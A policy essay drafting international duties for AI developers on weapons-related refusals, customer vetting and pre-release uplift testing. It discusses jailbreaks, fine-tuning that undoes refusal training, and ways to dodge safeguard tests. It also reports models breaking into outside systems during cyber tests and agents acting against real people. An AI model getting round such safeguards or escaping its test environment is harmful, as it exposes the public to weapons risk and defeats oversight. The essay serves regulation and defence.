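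Real attempts to get past a safeguard aren't fully independent, because people learn from their failures and pass on what works. Suppose 200 users try equally often, and one has a universal jailbreak that always works while the others have nothing that ever works. The safeguard still blocks 99.5% of attempts, but the user with the jailbreak succeeds at the first attempt, before any ban. Reality lies somewhere between this case and full independence. A regulator who knows only the average block rate can't tell which is closer, and would learn more from how long a skilled tester takes to find a jailbreak that works reliably.

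Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if their failures are independent. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made more independent mistakes than two separate classifiers did, which is one reason the combination works well. A developer that stacks three similar classifiers may gain much less protection than multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

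A successful attempt also falls far short of producing a weapon. OpenAI reasons that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so it places safeguards along the whole chain. If a plan needed ten forbidden answers and the user could make 200 independent attempts at each, the chance of getting all ten would be about 1%, and the user would still face the practical barriers in the laboratory. This calculation doesn't hold for a universal jailbreak, which could supply most of the answers at once. For that reason, Cunningham and colleagues counted only strategies that worked on most of their questions. The argument is also weaker for people with training, since a microbiologist whose virus cultures keep dying may need only one answer.

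### The cost to legitimate science

Anthropic's newest classifier design refused only one in 2,000 requests when the company tested it on a month of real traffic. But that figure covers all users, including those whose requests have nothing to do with biology. If working biologists made 1% of all requests and received all the refusals, they would have one in 20 of their requests refused. Those proportions are hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues did find that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did.

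Fable 5 is the clearest case of over-blocking. Anthropic released it in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could significantly help a malicious user. The company says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. thezvi called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. In Anthropic's tests, an August update cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%, mostly by allowing ordinary questions about health and education. This relative figure doesn't show how many harmless questions the classifier still catches. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that researchers couldn't yet use Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development.

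Better classifiers will not remove this problem, because some good research looks like weapons work. Anthropic's examples are live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against, and captopril, a blood-pressure drug whose developers isolated toxic components of snake venom. Safeguards can also affect unrelated work. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a benchmark of computer tasks. The two are the same model, and Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

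However, developers can reduce the trade-off between refusing unsafe requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones. It also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so that other users don't face the same restrictions.

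The main reply to scientists is that developers can give vetted users more access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quotes Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND as proposing similar tiers of access to the most dangerous biological datasets, so that legitimate scientists could still use them.

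This works well for a large university that a developer can easily check, but poorly for a small laboratory in a country where the developer has no staff and can't verify anyone. A duty that rewarded only blocking would make this problem worse, because the easiest way to comply would be to refuse every question about biology and vet nobody. Developers should therefore have to measure and report how often they block harmless scientific questions, as well as how well they stop dangerous ones.

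### Three possible wordings

The simplest wording would require developers to "train models to refuse" weapons requests. A regulator could check training records and count refusals on test questions. But a developer could comply by training its model on a few hundred blunt requests and ignoring disguised ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI trained both models to refuse, so both would satisfy this wording. The wording also leaves out classifiers, monitoring and bans, and could oblige companies to keep using refusal training even after a better method exists.

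A second option is to require developers to "prevent meaningful assistance" with CBRN weapons. This wording describes what the public wants, covers every layer and would not go out of date. It would apply equally to contractors' and customers' conversations. After an incident, a regulator could read the stored conversation and ask experts whether the model had helped.

Before an incident, regulators would have much less to check. Read literally, the wording allows no failures, so every developer whose model the AI Security Institute has tested might be in breach. Regulators would probably soften it into a duty to make reasonable efforts, and companies would then argue about what is reasonable. A developer could comply on paper by defining "meaningful" assistance very narrowly, pointing out that each fact was already in a journal, or noting that nobody had yet built a weapon with its model.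 The wording could also accidentally outlaw trusted access. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, and vetted biologists can use it. To keep such access legal, the text would need to specify assistance to *unauthorised* users.

The third wording would require developers to "show that safeguards withstand a stated level of attack". A regulator could check who the testers were, how long they worked, what tools they had and what they extracted, and could have others repeat the test. Developers already produce this kind of evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic published a written case for its safeguards, covering the threat, the protective measures, the test results and its judgement of whether the measures were sufficient.

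The duty's effect then depends on how precisely the guidance states the level. Cunningham and colleagues' last system would pass a test that allows no strategy to get detailed answers to all eight questions, but would fail one that allows no strategy to get more than five. It also matters which products the test covers. In April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biological safety questions from a fresh conversation without alerting its moderation system. That standard is clear, but according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), the offer covered only the desktop version of the company's coding tool, not the API or the ChatGPT website.

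A developer could comply with this wording on paper by hiring inexperienced testers, reusing questions from the classifier's training data, or loosening the safeguards the week after the test. The guidance can rule out each of these tactics, but it is harder to rule out ways around a word like "meaningful". Independent testers should choose the questions and keep them secret. They should test every product that includes the model, along with any weaker model that answers in its place, and repeat the test after important changes.

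### Deciding how serious a jailbreak is

Since testers will keep finding jailbreaks, the duty also has to distinguish serious ones from trivial ones. The United States had no agreed way to do this in June 2026, when the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by withdrawing the models from everyone. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports the company's complaint that it had received only verbal evidence of a potential, narrow jailbreak. Access returned by July. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic promised the government earlier access to some future models and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity. The episode is a warning for an international duty, because users worldwide lost access on one government's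 judgement.

The draft scale that Anthropic published that July rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. The scale applies only to cyberattacks, but all four criteria also make sense for weapons.

Anthropic measures the gain against whatever attackers already have, including other widely available models, and this would need to change for weapons. In its example, a jailbreak that found a certain famous software flaw would have been serious in 2021 but would score zero today, when every scanner detects it. That is sensible for software, which people can repair, but for biological weapons it could let one careless company lower the standard for all the others. Once that company's model gave dangerous answers freely,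 a competitor's failure would count as adding nothing. The baseline for weapons should therefore leave out other AI models, as California's exception for public information does.

### A text for the refusal duty

The second and third wordings work best together, with one stating the aim and the other the proof. The operative paragraph could read:

> All States shall require frontier developers to maintain safeguards that prevent unauthorised users from obtaining meaningful assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to show through independent testing that those safeguards withstand the level of attack set out in the guidance.

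The guidance would specify how skilled the testers must be, how many hours they must spend, what result counts as failure, and the deadline for repairing serious jailbreaks. A developer would breach the duty if it released a model that had failed the test, left conversations unprotected, or missed a repair deadline. Discovering a new jailbreak would not in itself be a breach. If it were, companies would have a reason to stop looking for jailbreaks.

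Separate levels for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons would be sensible, since the same model can be 30 times harder to jailbreak on one subject than on another. The first level for biology could be close to what the best-protected models already withstand. Davies's comparison of 30 minutes with five hours suggests that this would require some large developers to spend much more on safeguards, using methods their competitors already have.

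## Writing the duty to verify customers

The refusal duty would keep "unauthorised users" from getting help with weapons, so somebody has to decide who is authorised. Each developer now decides by its own rules, and neither the EU nor any American state tells it how. An international text could make developers check every customer, or only those who want something that the developer blocks for everyone else. Checking the smaller group is better because developers can check a few thousand biologists thoroughly, while checking everyone would mean collecting millions of passports to find very few weapon-makers.

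### Whom to check, and for what

People who chat with a model in an app get one answer at a time, and each answer has to get past the refusal training and the classifiers. API customers send requests in bulk, often on behalf of their own users, with whom the developer has no direct contact. Resellers and cloud platforms add another company between the developer and the user. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company may limit access to its more permissive models through such platforms, because OpenAI knows less there about who the user is and what the request is for.

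Fine-tuning customers need stricter checks than any of these because they can change how the model behaves. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that a small amount of further training could undo much of a commercial model's refusal training, and that even harmless data weakened it somewhat. A developer therefore can't rely on inspecting the training data for signs of bad intent. The altered model also remains available, so the customer can ask it any number of questions or let other people use it. The developer's classifiers can still check the answers, but the developer can no longer rely on the model to refuse harmful requests. Far fewer customers fine-tune models than chat with them, so a stricter check is practical.

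A developer can check four things about a customer:

- Identity gives the police someone to look for, and makes it harder for a banned user to come back.
- An institution makes a scientific need plausible and can supervise the user.
- A stated purpose lets the developer notice when someone who applied to study plant diseases starts asking about human ones, but it is the easiest of the four to invent.
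- Sanctions lists are cheap to consult but contain only people whom governments have already named.

Governments disagree about which users are dangerous, so the text could require developers to check customers only against the Security Council's sanctions list, which all member states must already enforce. National law could require checks against longer lists.

A developer knows least about a customer at sign-up, so it makes sense to run the strict check when the customer asks for more access, and to repeat it when the project or the team changes. A drafter also has to specify which records the developer keeps and for how long. American banks must keep customers' identifying details for five years after an account closes. Anthropic's 30-day retention period also covers its Mythos models by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Thirty days may be too short for biology, where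 a project can take many months, but keeping every conversation for years would seriously intrude on customers' privacy. One compromise is to keep identity records for years and delete conversations early unless a classifier has flagged them.

### What developers check now

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations seeking access to its most advanced models through the API, Singh reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may now check a business against company registers or tax records and screen it for risk. A person must show an original government document and sometimes take a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. This limit makes it harder for a user to get round a ban by opening 40 accounts, because they would need 40 people's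 documents.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks, carried out by an outside firm, Persona. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reported in April 2026 that the checks applied in a "small number of cases". Most people who chat with these models have not had to show identification.

Under trusted access, the developer also asks whether a customer has a good reason to get what others can't. OpenAI has built up its biology schemes in stages. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes one for selected institutions that already have a contract with the company. Its models may give them more detailed answers on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, but still block anything related to weaponising biology. The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* are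 more specific. The organisation must have a research purpose that fits its mission, and must tell OpenAI of any suspected misuse within 24 hours. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders and a named person who oversees access.

Under these terms, the doctoral student whose virus cultures are dying could not apply alone, and the university would have to accept responsibility for how the student used the model.

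Both companies also run schemes for cybersecurity. A CBRN duty would not cover these, but they are more detailed than the biology schemes and show how tiers can work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), while OpenAI was expanding its own scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Both companies now let individuals apply for a lower tier and reserve the higher ones for organisations.

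| Scheme | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Controls on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology access | Organisations | Broader use of its main models for biology | Named overseer; misuse reported within 24 hours |
| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Organisations doing research with a clear public benefit | A specialised biology model | Approved users only, in secure systems |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life scientists; only US organisations at first | Mythos models with safeguards adapted to professional research | Conversations kept for 30 days by default |
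| Daybreak (OpenAI) | Individuals for the lower tier; organisations for both | Fewer refusals in security work; specialised models in the upper tier | Approved accounts and internal use only |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Individuals for the lowest of three tiers; organisations for all | Work from malware analysis to authorised test attacks on critical systems | Data retention and human review of automated alerts, with some exemptions |

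Applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* must supply more evidence for higher tiers. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days. For the middle tier, a testing firm needs proof such as an industry accreditation, and Anthropic prefers evidence in a public register to a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile. Anthropic limits each organisation to 75 users in the middle tier and 25 in the top tier. It reviews every application for the top tier together with the US government.

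Neither company has published much about how well its vetting works, but there is one known failure. OpenAI itself found and fixed a technical fault in its verification process for individual Daybreak users, removed access from the affected accounts and invited their owners to apply again. A regulator would want to know how many people had wrongly gained access, and for how long.

### Banks, cloud providers and gene-synthesis companies

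Banks have checked customers for decades. In the United States a bank must obtain a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify enough of this to be reasonably sure who the person is. It examines riskier customers more closely and reports suspicious transactions to the government.

The evidence that customer checks stop crime is poor. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that states seize or freeze much less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. That figure understates the benefit of the checks, because it doesn't count criminals who were deterred or cases that the police solved with bank records. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman report a more direct test. They posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms around the world that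 set up companies for clients, a business to which international identification standards also apply. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens did better than firms in rich countries such as the United States, so a state's wealth doesn't guarantee that its companies carry out the checks.

A bank that discovers a crime late can sometimes freeze the money, but an AI developer can't take back an answer. Checking customers before giving them access is therefore more useful for AI developers than for banks, while keeping records to help the police afterwards is less useful.

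The cloud model has never been properly tried. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). The proposal grew out of a January 2021 executive order on foreign cyberattacks. Rapa and Evans, in *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*, describe its requirements as "Know Your Customer" rules, a term from banking, and note that they extended to foreign resellers. Companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

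The rule is still a proposal. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists it at the stage it reached when public comments closed in April 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* also records no final version. The trade group i2Coalition (2024) objected that the definition of a cloud service lacked "a coherent and rational scope" and that companies could not tell what would count as a sufficient "risk-based" programme. Both objections would also apply to a duty on AI developers to verify customers "as appropriate". A rule that covers only foreign customers has a further problem, because a company has to check every customer to find out who is foreign.

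The US government has since imposed customer checks through export licences instead. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), some licences to send advanced chips to China require the recipient to screen customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes this as part of a wider practice of setting such conditions case by case. The method works quickly because the exporter needs the licence. But it doesn't affect who asks a chatbot about viruses, because it only controls who rents computing power.

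Gene-synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, are the closest model. Members of an industry consortium founded in 2009 compare each order with known dangerous sequences and screen the customer. If an order looks dangerous, the company checks more closely whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Trusted access works similarly, except that the classifier replaces the sequence check.

However, when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed test orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 companies, 36 shipped the DNA. The test covered the companies' screening as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the failure came from poor customer checks. In most countries such screening has been voluntary, and a careful company bears costs that a careless competitor avoids. A binding duty would remove that disadvantage, but *Global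 Shell Games* shows that having a rule does not ensure that companies follow it.

Nobody can calculate a bank's or DNA company's detection rate from its own records, because those records don't show how many criminals it failed to notice. In both sets of test orders, researchers got usable figures by posing as customers. An AI duty should likewise require independent testers to apply for trusted access under invented identities and count how often they get it.

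### Twenty people among a million

Suppose a developer has one million customers, 20 of whom want to build a weapon. The developer screens every customer with a check that flags 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These figures are invented, and the check is probably more accurate than any real one.

It flags 18 of the 20, along with 1% of the other 999,980 customers, or about 10,000 people. Only one in 557 of the flagged customers is a person the developer is looking for. An investigator who spent an hour on each would need more than five years to finish. If the developer closed all the flagged accounts, it would shut out about 10,000 innocent people to stop 18, and the two it missed would still have access.

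A second check on the people flagged would help a great deal if it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first's. But an honest researcher at a new institute with no public record could easily fail both checks for the same reason. If the second check cleared only 90% of the innocent people flagged, rather than 99%, about 1,000 of them would remain on the list. In either case, it would also wrongly clear about two more of the people sought.

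The developer could instead check only customers who apply for unblocked biology. Say there are 5,000 of these, including ten of the 20.

| Who is screened | People flagged | Ill-intentioned people among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers, one check | 10,018 | 18 | 1 in 557 |
| All customers, two checks with unrelated mistakes | 116 | 16 | 1 in 7 |
| All customers, two checks with related mistakes | 1,016 | 16 | 1 in 63 |
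| 5,000 applicants, one check | 59 | 9 | 1 in 7 |

The same check does better in the last row than in the first because one applicant in 500 is ill-intentioned, compared with one customer in 50,000. An investigator could go through 59 names in less than two weeks, and the developer could even telephone all 5,000 laboratories. The ten ill-intentioned people who didn't apply still have to get past the refusal training and the classifiers.

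In this example, one ill-intentioned applicant passes the vetting and gets a more helpful model than the public has. Trusted access can therefore make things worse if the vetting is careless. The developer has to keep monitoring approved users and be able to withdraw their access quickly.

### Objections to the checks

TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some Claude users worried their identity data might be stored and put to other uses. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who people are and to meet its safety and legal obligations, doesn't train models on it, and shares it beyond its fraud-prevention partners only where the law requires. That legal exception is difficult for an international duty, which would also apply in countries that jail their critics. If every chatbot user had to show a passport,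 such a government could demand to know who had asked what. This is the best reason to exempt ordinary users from identity checks. For the people whom developers do check, the text can forbid other uses of the records and set a date for deleting them, but those limits won't stop a government that wants to ignore them.

Companies also have secrets to protect. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a new system that lets business customers keep their conversations in cloud storage they control. Automated monitoring still runs, but by default the customer does any human review. This is sensible for a law firm but riskier for a laboratory whose biology requests are not blocked, because the person who reviews an alert might be the person who caused it. Someone outside the laboratory should therefore see those alerts.

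The schemes have also favoured scientists in rich countries, especially Americans. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to add others in the US and abroad. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, some organisations it had already vetted could apparently still use the older Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Scientists who had never had a chance to apply, such as a virologist in Kampala, would not have had that access.

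Access can widen quickly when a company wants it to. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the model in April for American customers, and by September eligible organisations anywhere could apply. But eligibility rules can still exclude people. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* limits one discounted plan to senior researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions, which is a reasonable way to prevent abuse but leaves out anyone who works independently. A duty could require developers to accept confirmation from a national academy or a public health institute when they can't check a laboratory themselves. It could also forbid them to refuse applicants solely because of nationality, and require them to give rejected applicants reasons and an appeal. Requiring reasons and an appeal would change current practice, since OpenAI says that nobody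 can manually override its verification results and that it won't give details of a decision.

Determined people can use false identities. Anthropic says that operations to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts, so ordinary sign-up doesn't stop a well-organised group. A laboratory with a history, colleagues and an entry in a public register is harder to invent than a person, which is a good reason to check a customer's institution as well as their passport.

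Customers who misuse a model under their real identities may be the bigger problem. The FBI concluded that a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. A scientist like that would pass every check on identity, institution and purpose. No form of customer verification deals with this well. The insider controls in OpenAI's biology terms are at least meant to address it, and a second person who can see how colleagues use the model might notice something that wouldn't show up in a passport check.

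Approved customers might also resell their access. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell it or to build it into products for outsiders. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a security firm offers its clients, and has not yet opened applications for products that let those clients write their own requests to the model. It also limits how long some access credentials last, so a stolen or borrowed one soon stops working. The duty to verify customers should likewise extend to resellers, who would have to make the same checks as the developer. The developer would remain responsible if a reseller failed to make them.

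Finally, customers might move to a provider that checks nobody. Only a duty that covers all the leading developers can prevent this among hosted models, which is the strongest argument for making it international. The duty can't stop people from downloading a model instead, because then there is no customer to verify. Strict checks on everyone would encourage switching by giving millions of people with nothing to hide a reason to move to services with weaker safeguards. Most customers would have no such reason if developers checked only those who want dangerous capabilities.

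### A tiered clause or a universal one

A universal clause would require developers to verify the identity of every customer. It would be easy to write and inspect, and it would avoid arguments about which capabilities are dangerous. It would also help the police trace someone who used a jailbreak without ever applying for trusted access. But the million-customer example shows how little such a check would find, and it would end anonymous use of AI in every country that complied.

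A tiered clause can keep part of the benefit by requiring an identity check when a classifier repeatedly flags an account for weapons requests. The owner could then prove who they are or lose the account. The operative paragraph could read:

> All States shall require frontier developers, and those who resell access to their models, to verify the identity, institution and purpose of customers before allowing them to fine-tune a model or to use capabilities withheld from the public because of the risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. States shall ensure that developers and resellers do not refuse customers solely because of their nationality, and that refused customers receive reasons and may appeal.

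The paragraph would need an exception for people on the Security Council's sanctions list. The guidance would set out the tiers:

| Kind of access | Minimum check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat and API use, with all safeguards on | None, unless classifiers repeatedly flag the account |
| Fine-tuning, with classifiers still running | Verified person or organisation, stated purpose, and a test of the altered model before use |
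| Unblocked biology, chemistry or nuclear subjects | Verified institution and project, named users, insider controls, outside review of alerts and yearly renewal |

This version is weak because it lets developers decide what to withhold from the public. A developer that withheld nothing would have nobody to verify under the last row. The refusal duty closes most of that gap, because a model that gave everyone meaningful help with a weapon would fail the duty's test. GovAI's recommendation that developers evaluate trusted access separately also applies here, since the strictness of the last row should depend on what the unblocked version can do.

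Regulators would judge compliance by results as well as paperwork. Each year they could send every developer a few dozen applications from invented laboratories, mixed with some from real but little-known laboratories in poorer countries, and publish how many of each kind the developer approved.

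## Writing the duty to test before release

The more a model could help with weapons, the more strictly its developer should block weapons requests and the more carefully it should vet the people it exempts. Only testing can show how much help a model could give. The EU already requires tests before release, and several bills in Congress would too, but "test" can mean anything from an afternoon of automated questions to a two-month laboratory trial. A worldwide duty should specify what the tests must establish and require developers to report the results while their government can still stop the release.

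### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures how much a model could help someone build a weapon if it had no safeguards. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get that help from the version customers use. Weak safeguards do little harm if the model provides no more help than a textbook, and a very capable model may be acceptable if its safeguards are strong. But safeguards can fail suddenly, for example when a thief copies the model or someone finds a universal jailbreak, and only the capability test shows how dangerous the model would then be.

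People testing a model's capabilities need a version that doesn't refuse. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) scored each refusal as zero when measuring how well models did on their own at a virology design task. A model that could answer every question but refused to would have scored the same as one that could answer none. To avoid this, a developer can switch off the classifiers and either supply a version from before refusal training or fine-tune the model to remove the refusals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running models without the safeguards used on release as standard in cybersecurity tests.

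That version is also the worst one to lose control of. Anthropic found four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests because a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. During a test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. A duty to test should therefore include rules on secure test sites.

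### From question sets to laboratory trials

The cheapest capability test is a set of questions with known answers. A computer can ask and mark thousands of them in a day, so a developer can repeat the test on every version. NIST, the US government's standards laboratory, proposes common practices for such tests in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. But experts usually write the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Published questions can also spread, and a few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found some of theirs posted online in full, where a developer could also collect them as training data.

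Comparison with experts costs more but makes the scores easier to interpret. For example, a score of 40% on a virology test is worrying if specialists average 20%, even if it sounds harmless on its own. The conditions have to be fair, though. Zhang and colleagues' experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no help from peers, which probably made the AI look better.

In an agent task, the model uses software tools to work on a long job by itself, such as analysing genetic data. Testers have to build a realistic environment and grade many intermediate steps. The result shows whether the model can do the work rather than only describe it, at least for work done on a computer.

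An uplift trial is the most expensive method and the only one that measures uplift directly. Researchers give some participants the model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do. These trials have no settled standard. NIST announced a draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

### Three trials with different answers

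Three trials published in 2026 measured different parts of the problem. Zhang and colleagues had novices solve biology problems on a screen. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had novices work in a real laboratory. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues asked people with a little scientific training to write attack plans, which experts rated.

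| Trial | Participants | Control group | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet without AI | Accuracy on eight sets of biology problems | 4.16 times more accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet without AI | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little or no training in the field | Internet search | Experts' ratings of written plans | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |

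The laboratory trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants with AI could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

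The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. It also did better at growing cells, a task close to the problem of the student whose virus cultures keep dying. There, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

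The models of mid-2025 therefore helped much more with tasks done on a screen than with laboratory work. They often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some participants also used the models badly. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded a photograph to it, and in Zhang and colleagues' study the models alone often did better than novices using them did. If people learn to use models better, or agents take over more of the work, uplift could rise even without better models.

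Neither result is a good estimate of today's risk. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to find, but its participants couldn't ask anyone for help and worked only 20 hours a week. Models have also improved a great deal since then. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, but this is weak evidence about newer classifiers.

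### The threshold-exceedance framework

A regulator needs a rule for deciding when uplift is too high. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, propose one that fixes the criteria before the trial begins. Participants must have minimal training in the relevant science, which for chemistry means at least one college course but no completed degree. Their plans must cover the main stages of an attack meant to cause at least 100 casualties.

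Amazon's trial divided the participants for each type of weapon into three groups. One group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise its plans on the second. Another planned without the model throughout, and the last used it from the start. This design lets evaluators measure how much the model helps with writing a new plan separately from how much it helps with improving an existing one.

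The framework then applies four criteria:

- Material uplift: plans written with the model score better on some measure than those written with public tools alone. The difference must be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.
- Expert-level instruction: experts rate at least 10% of a sample as good as teaching by an experienced specialist with a PhD.
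- Practical instruction: the model gives scientific or technical directions in more than 70% of cases.
- Reliability: the experts' estimates of a plan's chance of success exceed a threshold based on how often real attempts have succeeded.

A model exceeds the overall threshold only if it meets all four criteria. Amazon's unreleased model gave enough expert-level instruction for all four types of weapon, with shares from 19% for biological to 69% for chemical, but it met every criterion only for radiological weapons. Amazon then trained the model against the problems found and updated its content filter, and the results of a repeat test were below the thresholds.

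The result weakens the case for testing only biology, where the earlier evidence of AI's help was strongest. It also concerns radiological weapons, the one type of CBRN weapon that Resolution 1540 does not cover. A duty to test should require a separate result for each type.

Fixing the criteria in advance is the framework's main strength, because a developer can't change them after seeing the results. But the threshold is too lenient for a regulator, because a model that did little for people who already had a plan would pass even if it greatly helped people who started from nothing. The experts also judged plans that nobody had carried out, though no ethical trial could avoid that.

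The requirement of statistical significance is a bigger problem, because it rewards small trials. A developer that recruited five people per group would almost never find a significant difference, so it would nearly always pass. The guidance should instead require the developer to show that uplift is below a limit. If the limit were a doubling of the chance of success, Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 would look acceptable. But their interval extends to 2.62, so the developer would have to run a larger trial or treat the model as dangerous.

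### What 300 clean attempts prove

Safeguard tests have a similar problem. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get forbidden help, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of this clean result would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

When *p* is 1%, this comes to about 4.9%. A safeguard that let through one attempt in 100 would therefore pass the test about one time in 20. The testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%, but not that it is zero. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit after *n* clean attempts is 3 divided by *n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean attempts, and below one in 10,000 about 30,000.

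Even a 1% failure rate is poor protection against someone who can keep trying, and the calculation fails if the attempts are too alike. If the testers reworded each of ten ideas 30 times, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, they made only ten independent attempts, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%. Even from 300 different ideas, a regulator learns only about attackers who think like the testers. A report should therefore state the number of attempts, how many distinct strategies the testers tried, and who the testers were.

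### Who does the testing

A developer can test earliest and most often, because it has the model throughout training and knows how to get the best performance from it. But it loses money if a bad result delays the release.

A contractor can be more independent, depending on the contract. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might act against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they disclose that they worked only from the report and that Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future. Still, readers never learn of a review that a company vetoed,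 so reviews published under such terms may give too favourable a picture. The duty should forbid vetoes and let only the national authority remove dangerous details.

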